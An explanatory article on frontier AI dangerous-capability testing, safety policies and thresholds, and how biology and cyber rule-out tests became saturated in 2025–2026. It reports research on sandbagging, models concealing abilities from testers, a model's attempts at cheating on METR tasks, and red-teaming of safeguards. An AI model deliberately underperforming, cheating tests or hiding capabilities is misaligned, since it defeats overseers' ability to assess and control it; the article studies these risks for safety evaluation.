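# Saturated rule-out tests for dangerous AI capabilities and the turn to precautionary safeguards in 2025

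## Capability thresholds and the safeguards attached to them

AI companies use dangerous-capability tests to find out whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example by coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon. They run the tests mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Until early 2025, companies usually argued that ordinary protections were enough for a model's release because it had failed the tests. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that until then "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy. During that year, leading models began to pass. Nobody had shown that these models were dangerous, but developers could no longer cite failed tests as evidence of safety, and they began to switch on stronger protections as a precaution.

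Developers test models before release because training on a vast body of data can produce abilities that nobody chose or wanted. Mistakes may also be impossible to undo, because anyone who obtains a copy of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, may be able to remove its safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives this danger as the reason for guarding weights against theft. OpenAI's framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

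A frontier safety policy commits a developer to act on the results of these tests. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had policies, nine of which contained thresholds. The thresholds most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. These policies began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds.

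### The thresholds in force in spring 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 all of the company's existing models were at ASL-2, which combines training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse and enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves. The next level, ASL-3, has a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard calls for several layers of defence against persistent attempts at misuse, red-teaming (probing by experts who look for dangerous behaviour) to check those layers, and quick fixes when someone gets past them. The security standard protects model weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic expected the security standard alone to occupy roughly 5 to 10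 per cent of its employees.

The table sets out the thresholds that matter most for what happened in 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer and level | Ability that defines the level | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | Apply both halves of ASL-3 |
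| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Substantially strengthen the CBRN work of a moderately resourced state programme | Apply ASL-4, which Anthropic had yet to spell out |
| Anthropic, entry-level researcher (AI R&D-4) | Do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Apply ASL-3 security and write a case that risks from a model with misaligned goals are acceptable |
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat | Have security controls in place, and safeguards against misuse before release |
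| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Significantly assist a poorly resourced actor, with a substantial gain in the ability to cause mass casualties | Secure the weights to a moderate standard and justify the safeguards in writing before general release |

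OpenAI also set High and Critical levels for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches High in AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and they also cover cyberattacks and AI research. It has two more for models able to undermine human control. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold but continued to assess the area.

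These levels later changed. Anthropic (2026) comprehensively rewrote its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its own, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity.

The definitions in the table all describe effects on people and institutions rather than test scores. They use words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" that no test can measure directly, so two careful readers of the same results could disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic said it was uncertain how to choose a precise cut-off for CBRN-3 and that it kept a confidential list of specific abilities that would prompt stronger measures. The companies also use different baselines. Anthropic compares what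 an attacker with funding, up to a year and no specialised expertise could achieve using the model with what the same attacker could achieve using the online resources of 2023. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, and Google with a world in which the attacker uses no generative AI. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's.

A model that tests safely below a threshold may improve, through further training or better tools, before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind tries to account for this with "early warning evaluations", which have an alert threshold set low enough to go off if the model might reach the Critical Capability Level before it is next tested. After an alert, staff must assess how close the model is to that level and draw up a response plan, but stronger safeguards do not automatically come into force. The plan may range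 from extra monitoring of capabilities to a halt in deployment or development. If models improve too quickly for the alert to come in time, the company can test more often or lower the alert threshold.

### The burden of proof

Under its policy, Anthropic can keep a model at ASL-2 only if it shows that the model is sufficiently far below every relevant threshold. Otherwise, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". An inconclusive result therefore requires ASL-3, just as a positive one does. This rule shaped the events of 2025 more than any single definition did.

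Anthropic must do a full assessment when a model is notably more capable than the last one it fully assessed. It defines this as a gain on relevant tests equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in training effort, or as six months of accumulated improvements in the techniques for getting more out of a model. The assessment has four parts. Anthropic must argue that it has identified the most likely and most serious routes to harm. It must run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. These are mostly rule-out tests, which a model at the threshold should pass, so failing them is evidence of safety. It must demonstrate that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker cannot get sufficiently useful results from the model. And it must forecast, informally, whether further training and better techniques will change these conclusions before the next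 assessment.

Anthropic foresaw that this standard might be hard to meet. It noted in a footnote to the policy that there could be a substantial period when it cannot rule out the risk even though its models are not demonstrably close to a threshold. Once Anthropic moves a model to ASL-3, it no longer has to rule out CBRN-3, but it must carry out a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4, which requires the same kind of showing about CBRN-4.

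The burden was less strict than it may sound, because the policy puts no number on "sufficiently far." The first version, from 2023, set a sixfold safety buffer between the tested model and the threshold and fixed the tests in advance. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024, saying that its best tests changed too often to fix beforehand and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. After that, the company had to meet the burden with an argument that its leaders found convincing.

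Anthropic's policy prescribes the outcome when test results are uncertain, whereas OpenAI leaves the decision to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for more research. Under OpenAI's framework, the group is supposed to use holistic judgment on all the evidence. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross the threshold.

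### How developers test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the report published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describes an example of each main kind of test.

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote a multiple-choice virology test that combines text with images. A model earns credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Human experts averaged 22.1 per cent, and Anthropic used that score as its threshold for concern.

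An agent task gives the model software tools and a long piece of work to complete by itself. Anthropic built such tasks with SecureBio and two consultancies, Deloitte and Signature Science. The tasks follow the process of acquiring a dangerous pathogen, from designing the workflow to the laboratory protocols. To succeed, the model had to get every subtask right, because a real project can fail at any one of them.

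In the red-teaming exercise, Deloitte staff with long experience in biosecurity questioned the models over three days, playing through scenarios in which an adversary needs help with a difficult step. The exercise had no pass mark, and the experts instead wrote a report on whether releasing the models without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk.

An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans, and Anthropic divided the average score with the model by the average without it. Hypothetical averages of 40 per cent with the model and 20 per cent without it would mean an uplift of two.

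In every case, the tester substitutes a harmless or partial proxy task for the dangerous activity. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. OpenAI, which was releasing models increasingly often, runs automated tests on every model its framework covers. It saves expensive work, such as laboratory studies with human participants, for occasional "deep dives" that check whether the automated tests can be trusted.

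### Getting the model to do its best

A low score is reassuring only if the model could not have done better. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through careful prompts, software tools, repeated attempts and additional training. It matters because an attacker would make the same effort, possibly for months. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what a model may later turn out to be able to do.

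Refusals are the most obvious obstacle. A model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens scores zero on it, even if it could have answered correctly. Developers therefore test helpful-only models, which are versions without the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's policy requires this because the company assumes that users may find ways around the refusals, or that someone may steal the weights and train the refusals away. For Claude Opus 4, it tested several helpful-only versions and several with full safety training, all saved at different points in training, and reported every version's scores to the decision-makers. Testing several versions was useful because some did better in biology and others in cyber tasks. On one of the pathogen tasks, the final, safety-trained models outscored their helpful-only counterparts, so testing only helpful-only versions would have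 underestimated the models' capabilities.

Companies do not always meet their own standards. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought these evaluations were unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model's capabilities.

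### Who decides

At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team runs the tests and writes up the findings in a capability report. A separate group, Alignment Stress Testing, then reviews the report and writes a critique. Both documents go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who makes sure the company follows the policy, and these two make the decision. If they decide to release the model, they must first share the decision and the evidence with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on changes to the policy. The policy does not require either body to approve the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the company followed the same process six months later.

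The other two companies also keep the decision in-house. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can accept or reject, under the oversight of a board committee. At Google, internal councils approve the response plan after an alert. Outsiders take part as testers and advisers, and Anthropic promised to commission a third-party review about once a year. That review covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether it drew the right conclusion about a model.

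## How a rule-out test supports a claim of safety

Anthropic uses rule-out tests to establish that a model is below a capability threshold, and rule-in tests to establish that a model has crossed it. In a rule-out test, if the model misses a set target, the company concludes that the model does not yet have the ability in question. A rule-in test has a higher bar, requiring reliable performance on tasks that would themselves be worrying. It typically involves an uplift trial, so it takes far more work to run.

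The reasoning behind a rule-out test is that a model at the threshold would pass, so a model that fails is below the threshold. Researchers call this an inability argument. In its standard form, set out by Clymer and colleagues (2024) in *Safety Cases*, the developer claims that a model is too weak to cause unacceptable harm even with every restriction removed. A developer who shows this does not also have to show that the model's refusals will hold or that its filters will catch misuse. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) called inability the simplest and best understood argument for a model's safety, and observed that developers largely relied on it, explicitly or implicitly.

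Goemans and colleagues explain how a rule-out test supports a claim of safety, using cyberattacks as their example. They begin with a specific harm, in which a model enables someone with technical knowledge but no security expertise to attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in the field. They then choose proxy tasks called "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of text. One set of exercises covers finding weaknesses and another exploiting them. To set the pass marks, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search to help them. If the model cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level on the exercises, the developer infers that it could not do so in a real attack. The developer tests the easiest kinds of attack first, because a model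 that doesn't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

### What has to be true for the inference to hold

The logic is valid, so any weakness must be in the claim that a model at the threshold would pass. That claim assumes that the task is necessary for the harm, that the testers got the model's best performance, and that the model did not underperform on purpose.

A task is necessary if nobody could cause the harm with a model that fails it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) pointed out in *Declare and Justify* that failing a task does not rule out the harm if there is even one unanticipated way to cause it without that task. Anthropic wrote that consistent success on nine exercises in taking control of insecure software on a remote server was "likely a minimum requirement" for meaningful help in cyber operations, since real systems are more complex, change quickly and resist repeated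 intrusion attempts. For many other tests, the company did not state that success was necessary.

New models may also solve problems in ways the test's designers did not expect. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and escape screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The Claude 4 models scored lower than their predecessor on one criterion. Anthropic attributed the drop to differences in how the newer models approached molecular biology, which it was still investigating, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that the newer models were less capable.

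Even a perfect proxy covers only one route to harm. The developer must repeat the argument for every serious route, which assumes the developer is at least as good as the attackers at identifying those routes. Barnett and Thiergart thought that developers might eventually justify this assumption for human misuse, with enough help from domain experts. They were much more doubtful about models acting on their own, which might find routes that no human would.

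Testers can easily underestimate a model's best performance. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives the example of Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, based on one attempt at each task, but the score rose to about 0.72 when it was recalculated to allow several attempts. How much effort testers need to put into eliciting a model's abilities depends on the attacker. According to Goemans and colleagues, limited effort may be enough for a threat from amateurs. For a sophisticated attacker, testers should keep improving their prompts, tools and training until the remaining failures reflect the model's real limits and further work brings little gain. Even then, a state might have private data, such as a secret collection of software vulnerabilities, that would let it train the model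 further than the testers could.

A model might deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, to avoid restrictions or a shutdown. In late 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that models at the time could do this, but they included it in their argument because later models might. Their main safeguard is to train the model on correct solutions to the test tasks, which would normally reveal a hidden ability. To resist this training, a model would need a sudden and significant jump in capability, and steady progress across a family of models is some evidence that no such jump has occurred. Goemans and colleagues acknowledged that the training could also fail for ordinary reasons, such as solutions that do not suit the way the model works.

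Goemans and colleagues marked several of these assumptions as unsupported in their diagram, including the claim that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important ways to underestimate a model. They also warned that commercial pressure gives developers a reason to choose tasks on which their models do badly.

### Why passing proves little

If making a weapon requires ten skills, a model that fails a test because it lacks one of them cannot provide everything needed. A model that passes the test may still lack the other nine, so a pass does not show whether it has them all.

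*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) uses a series of biology tests to show how a rule-out test can support a claim of safety. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned questions that people could not answer simply by searching online. The best models did as well as doctoral students who had spent an hour on each question with full access to the internet. But making a laboratory procedure work takes more than knowing facts about viruses, and often requires several tries and adjustments to local conditions. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science, therefore tested whether models could work out why a procedure had gone wrong, and found them well below the level of a researcher with a doctorate. Righetti thought that result could reasonably reassure a company.

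He then supposed that a later model passed the troubleshooting test as well. An amateur might still not know what to ask it, or might be unable to measure tiny volumes of liquid without contaminating them. A company could test for that too, by having novices work in a laboratory with the model's help, but critics could still raise credible objections to a positive result. Righetti called this a "weird one-directionality". He predicted that companies would respond to each pass with a slightly harder test. He wrote that models might match experts on every existing test as soon as 2025 or 2026, while many decision-makers still found the evidence too flimsy to justify costly measures. He proposed agreeing in advance on what Anthropic would call a rule-in test, one hard and realistic enough that a pass would justify action, such as a large trial in which amateurs try to make a relatively harmless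 virus from start to finish.

### A worked example

Illustrative probabilities make the difference between a fail and a pass easier to see. Suppose that, before testing, a new model has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous capability. Suppose also that a dangerous model passes the test 95 per cent of the time, and a harmless model, meaning one below the threshold, passes 10 per cent of the time.

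Among 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. Of the dangerous ones, 95 would pass the test and 5 would fail, while 90 of the harmless ones would pass and 810 would fail. Only 5 of the 815 models that fail are dangerous, so a fail lowers the chance of danger from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, which nearly rules it out. Of the 185 that pass, 95 are dangerous, so a pass raises the chance to about 51 per cent, which leaves it unclear whether the model is dangerous.

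Bayes' rule gives the same results in odds form. The odds of danger after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which dangerous models produce that result divided by the rate at which harmless ones do. The odds start at 1 to 9. A fail multiplies them by 0.05/0.90, or one eighteenth, and a pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5.

Suppose next that models in general have improved, so that 90 per cent of harmless ones also pass. Now 905 of the 1,000 models pass, and 95 of those are dangerous. A pass leaves the chance of danger at about 10.5 per cent, barely above the initial 10 per cent, because the likelihood ratio has shrunk to about 1.06. A test is saturated when models pass it so easily that the result no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones.

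| Illustrative case | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working test | 95% | 10% | 0.6% | 51% |
| Working test, poor elicitation | 50% | 10% | 5.8% | 36% |
| Saturated test | 95% | 90% | 5.3% | 10.5% |

In the middle row, testers elicit capabilities poorly and half of the dangerous models fail. A fail then leaves more than nine times as much risk as before, though the test may look just as demanding to outsiders. Sandbagging would have the same effect. The strength of a rule-out therefore depends mostly on how often a dangerous model would fail, which developers can seldom measure because they have few or no models known to be dangerous.

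A pass on a saturated test barely changes the estimated chance that a model is dangerous, but it should not reassure the developer. The 10.5 per cent in the example is essentially the starting estimate, and the progress that led harmless models to pass is a reason to raise that estimate. If it rose to 30 per cent, a pass would leave the figure at about 31 per cent. The developer no longer has the evidence that used to lower it.

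### When a test counts as saturated

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer distinguish models of different capability. That definition is broader than the one that matters for safety thresholds. A rule-out test can stop being useful much earlier. If two models both score above the pass mark, the test cannot rule out danger for either, even if it still shows which is more capable.

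Anthropic declared its virology questions saturated because even Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model released with ASL-2 safeguards, scored above the human experts' average. Anthropic had already judged Sonnet 3.7 to be below the threshold, so in its view a model without the dangerous capability could score that high. Another test asked models to write an efficient program for finding near-duplicate lines in a large file. Anthropic had decided that a model which succeeded in fewer than a fifth of its attempts could not reliably do software work that takes a person two to eight hours. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in about a third, and the company declared the test "no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation".

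The developer usually decides when a test has reached this point, and may not do so consistently. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic, when testing Claude Sonnet 3.7, had called its version of LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology, saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, the company said only that they were below the threshold on the same test, without mentioning its earlier verdict.

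In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on models' inability to cause unacceptable harm, but thought that models would eventually cross dangerous thresholds if progress continued. Developers would then have to argue that nobody could use those capabilities to cause such harm. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control, as predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

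### Two lines and a middle zone

A developer that uses a single pass mark has to treat a model that barely passes the same way as one that gets everything right. Anthropic avoided this on some tests by setting two cut-off scores. On its long virology tasks, a score below 50 per cent counted towards ruling out the CBRN-3 threshold, and a score above 80 per cent counted towards ruling it in. A model that scored between the two required further evaluation.

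The lower line should be low enough that a dangerous model would rarely score below it, and the upper line high enough that a harmless model would rarely score above it. A wide gap between the lines makes both errors less likely, but it also leaves more models without a clear answer. In the terms of the worked example, a score in the gap has a likelihood ratio fairly close to one, because dangerous and harmless models land there at fairly similar rates, so it does little to tell them apart.

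Anthropic applied the same idea to its trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon. It judged that risk would remain acceptable if the model raised participants' average score to no more than 2.8 times the control group's, and that five times or more would mean significant additional risk. The company called it conservative to use these figures even though it considered a written exercise a much weaker test than a real attempt, which would also require materials, practical skill and persistence. Stein-Perlman called the thresholds "absurd". A middle zone helps only if both thresholds are set correctly, and the developer has to justify each one separately.

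Under Anthropic's burden of proof, the lower threshold matters more than the upper one, because a result that stayed ambiguous after further evaluation would lead to ASL-3 anyway. In practice, Anthropic weighed each score against its other evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 scored between the two thresholds on both virology tasks, and Anthropic still kept it at ASL-2.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made the most general objection to rule-outs in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They argued that when a model succeeds at a test, this proves it can do at least that much, which is a lower bound on its capability, but when it fails, this proves only that these testers, using these methods, did not get it to succeed.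 A failure does not give an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether someone else could have got more out of the model.

The main example of poor elicitation is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting flaws in software. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of one common type of flaw. Google researchers on Project Naptime then built better tools around the same model, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Stein-Perlman cited a jump from 5 to 100 per cent as a case in which Meta had ruled out danger on the basis of poor elicitation. He agreed with Meta that its model was not dangerous but called the company's reasoning "totally wrong".

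Barnett and Thiergart added that models can learn from material in their prompts. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might look safe, yet could pick up what it lacks while working on the problem. Training a model on correct solutions also cannot expose every hidden ability, because nobody has solutions to train on for tasks beyond human ability. They thought both problems were inherent in judging models by their behaviour and that more thorough testing would not remove them.

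Mahran (2026) has since given the objection a mathematical form. *What Lies Beyond Perception* represents the tester and the model by the distinctions each can draw between inputs. If a model can draw every distinction the tester can, and knows which inputs the tester can tell apart, it can ignore any finer distinctions and answer as if it saw no more than the tester. But a model cannot fake a distinction it is unable to draw, because it must give the same answer to two inputs that the tester can tell apart. Testing can therefore establish a minimum for what a model distinguishes but not a maximum, so a safety case based on behaviour alone has to assume that the model is cooperating. The proof shows what a sufficiently able model could conceal and does not estimate how likely any model is to do so. It also concerns only the ability to draw distinctions, which a model needs for a task but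 which does not guarantee that it can do the task.

Barnett and Thiergart conceded that testers can rule out misuse without finding the limit of what a model can do, as long as they get more out of it than any attacker could. Testers have advantages over attackers, such as access to helpful-only models and the freedom to train the model further. Barnett and Thiergart considered this feasible in principle, at least against amateurs, but thought that the tests of 2024 fell well short. The approach also depends on keeping the model's weights secure, since a thief who has them can do everything the testers can. They saw no comparable standard for a model acting on its own.

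### Margins and continuity

A rule-out test never proves an upper bound on a model's capabilities, but it can support a claim of safety by showing that the model is so far below the threshold that no plausible testing error would close the gap. Goemans and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they recommend setting thresholds low enough that an unexpected improvement in elicitation would not by itself make a model dangerous. A large hidden leap in the latest model is also less likely if capabilities have risen steadily from one model to the next and people have used the earlier models widely without disaster.

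METR made an argument of this kind in November 2025 about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. It assessed whether this model, or others that OpenAI might develop in the following six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive independently of human control. METR estimated that the model succeeds half of the time on tasks that take a human expert 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This measure, called the time horizon, was in line with the trend from earlier models.

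METR then checked whether it had underestimated the model. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting the model's attempts at cheating as successes raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. To check for saturation, METR combined the best result any model had achieved on each task. This composite had a time horizon of about ten hours, so the tests could still have measured a much stronger model. METR also read the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. It found none, but called this evidence weak and wrote that it was "not as confident as we'd like to be".

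Finally, METR projected the trend in time horizons forward to April 2026 on pessimistic assumptions. It allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally somewhat before releasing this one, and it took a figure near the top of the projected range, 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger. The tested model's own horizon would reach 20 hours only if METR had underestimated it more than sevenfold.

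That substantial margin answers much, but not all, of the objection about poor elicitation. METR relied on OpenAI's assurances, which it did not independently verify, that the company had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically and had not trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR also said it could not rule out a break in the trend, for example through a breakthrough in algorithms. The argument weakens as models improve, because the margin shrinks while an error could do more harm.

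A new model's similarity to an earlier one is weaker evidence of safety when the developer has no fixed threshold. Anthropic had this problem with a set of questions about creative ways to engineer harmless organisms, which it used as a weak proxy for the skills needed to design new biological weapons. It had no human baseline and did not know what score would be worrying, so it treated a result similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence of safety. The company warned that this reasoning could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which each model is only slightly better than the last and nobody notices when one crosses the threshold. It therefore did not treat the questions as a strong rule-out of CBRN-4.

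## How models came to pass the biology and cyber tests

By February 2026, Claude models had passed nearly every automated test that Anthropic used to rule out dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had met or exceeded the threshold on all but one of its CBRN-3 tests. The automated CBRN-4 tests were largely saturated, and the company said all of its cyber tests were saturated too. Models had passed some of these thresholds before Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025. Some passes mean much more than others, because the tests measured different things and Anthropic did not set all of the thresholds in the same way.

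### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a multiple-choice test of how well a model can troubleshoot complicated laboratory work with viruses. Many questions depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists pick up through experience and seldom write down. The test's writers also avoided questions that people could answer by searching the internet. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) judged the VCT substantially more informative about real biological risk than the other tests in common use.

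Anthropic set its threshold at 22.1 per cent, the average score of experts who had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-fields. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten that average by spring 2025, when Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 scored slightly higher than Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly lower. Ho and Berg noted that by June OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 43.8 per cent, about twice the experts' average. In November, Anthropic reported 47.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

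Scores have continued to rise, though more slowly. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 58 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, 59 per cent for Claude Mythos 5 and 55 per cent for Claude Opus 5, against the same line. Gaps this small mean little, since Opus 5 had outscored Mythos 5 by 59 per cent to 56 before Anthropic's recent update to its version of the test.

Ho and Berg thought Anthropic had probably made a mistake in calling the VCT saturated. A score of 43.8 per cent is far from perfect, and they found it implausible that half the questions could be faulty, given how thoroughly the writers had reviewed them. The best score has since risen by about 15 percentage points, which supports their view. For ruling out CBRN-3, though, only the threshold mattered, and models had exceeded it.

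### LAB-Bench and WMDP

FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to find out whether models would make useful research assistants in biology. Anthropic used four parts of it, covering interpreting figures, understanding laboratory protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. The threshold was performance at or above human level on all four. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 reached human level on three but was far below it at interpreting figures. Six months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 90.7 per cent on protocols, 85.2 per cent on sequences and 75.8 per cent on cloning, all above the human baseline. On figures it scored 69.2 per cent, still below the baseline, even with a tool for cropping the images.

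Strictly speaking, then, Opus 4.5 had not crossed the line. Anthropic still left LAB-Bench out of its threshold tests for Opus 4.6, explaining that it had omitted saturated tests that could neither rule a capability out nor rule it in. That seems reasonable, since an attacker working with the model could read the figures themselves, and the model's weakness at reading them was therefore poor evidence of safety.

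LAB-Bench was not designed to measure risky skills, as Ho and Berg pointed out, and it was never a close match for the danger. In the protocol questions, a model has to find errors inserted into published procedures. These errors may not resemble the mistakes people make in a real laboratory, and an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is even further from practical work. It consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and others on cybersecurity. Its designers wanted to help researchers develop ways of making models "unlearn" dangerous information. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions resembled a science quiz, and considered the test largely saturated by June 2025.

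Developers did not publish a WMDP score that they would consider dangerous, so it is hard to say when models reached that level. Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not specified a worrying score for any of their biology tests. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, named both WMDP and the VCT in its safety policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. But its condition for releasing a model was that the model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This measures how often the model refuses, so a model that knew all the answers could still meet the condition. xAI said it planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks.

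### Creative and computational biology

Anthropic used harder tests for CBRN-4, the threshold concerning state weapons programmes. One was the set of "creative biology" questions about engineering harmless organisms. The questions still had no passing score, but SecureBio, which wrote them, guessed in May 2025 that experts would score about 10 per cent. Biologists with doctorates later scored 14 per cent on some of the questions, but this was of little use as a passing score because Anthropic had already recorded 41 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

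Anthropic therefore compared each model with earlier ones. It called Claude Opus 4's score of 45 per cent generally comparable to earlier models' scores, and described the rise from 48.8 per cent for Opus 4.1 to 52.4 per cent for Opus 4.5 as slight. It first reported a substantial increase when Opus 4.6 scored 60.3 per cent, almost 1.5 times Sonnet 3.7's score. Anthropic had warned of this kind of gradual rise, which it called a frog-boiling effect.

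The six computational biology tasks had clearer thresholds. Anthropic developed them with the consultancy Faculty, which helped set a lower and an upper bound for each. The tasks involve analysing and designing biological sequences with specialised software. In May 2025, models were clearly below the lower bound on four of the six, which Anthropic took as a sign that models were far from being able to speed up such work. Opus 4.5 crossed the lower bound on three tasks in November. Opus 4.6 crossed it on all six in February 2026, so the tasks could no longer support a rule-out.

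### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

Anson Ho and Arden Berg published their review in June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Opus 4. They read eight developers' model reports and classified the biology tests described there. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had released no information about whether they had run any. Anthropic described ten tests for Opus 4 and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini, while Google DeepMind and Meta gave less detail. Benchmarks, which the review defines as closed-ended questions with automatic grading, made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

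To measure saturation, Ho and Berg collected published model and human expert scores on 11 biology and chemistry benchmarks. In early 2023, models mostly scored below the experts. By mid-2025, they clearly outscored the experts on most of the benchmarks and were approaching perfect scores, with the VCT as the main exception.

Ho and Berg called good scores on these benchmarks "highly ambiguous" as evidence of risk. Models might have been just starting to enable some amateurs to make biological weapons, or the benchmarks might have been misleading because they leave out so much of what makes laboratory work difficult. Ho and Berg gave extra weight to the VCT because it is hard and focuses on practical knowledge, but they remained sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions.

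Ho and Berg also considered two objections from people who doubt that language models pose much biological risk. The first is that making a weapon takes manual skill, which people learn by doing and which written questions do not test. The second is that it takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg accepted that existing tests barely measured either obstacle, but did not think this settled the matter, because virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles and quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out. They therefore judged Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3 largely justified.

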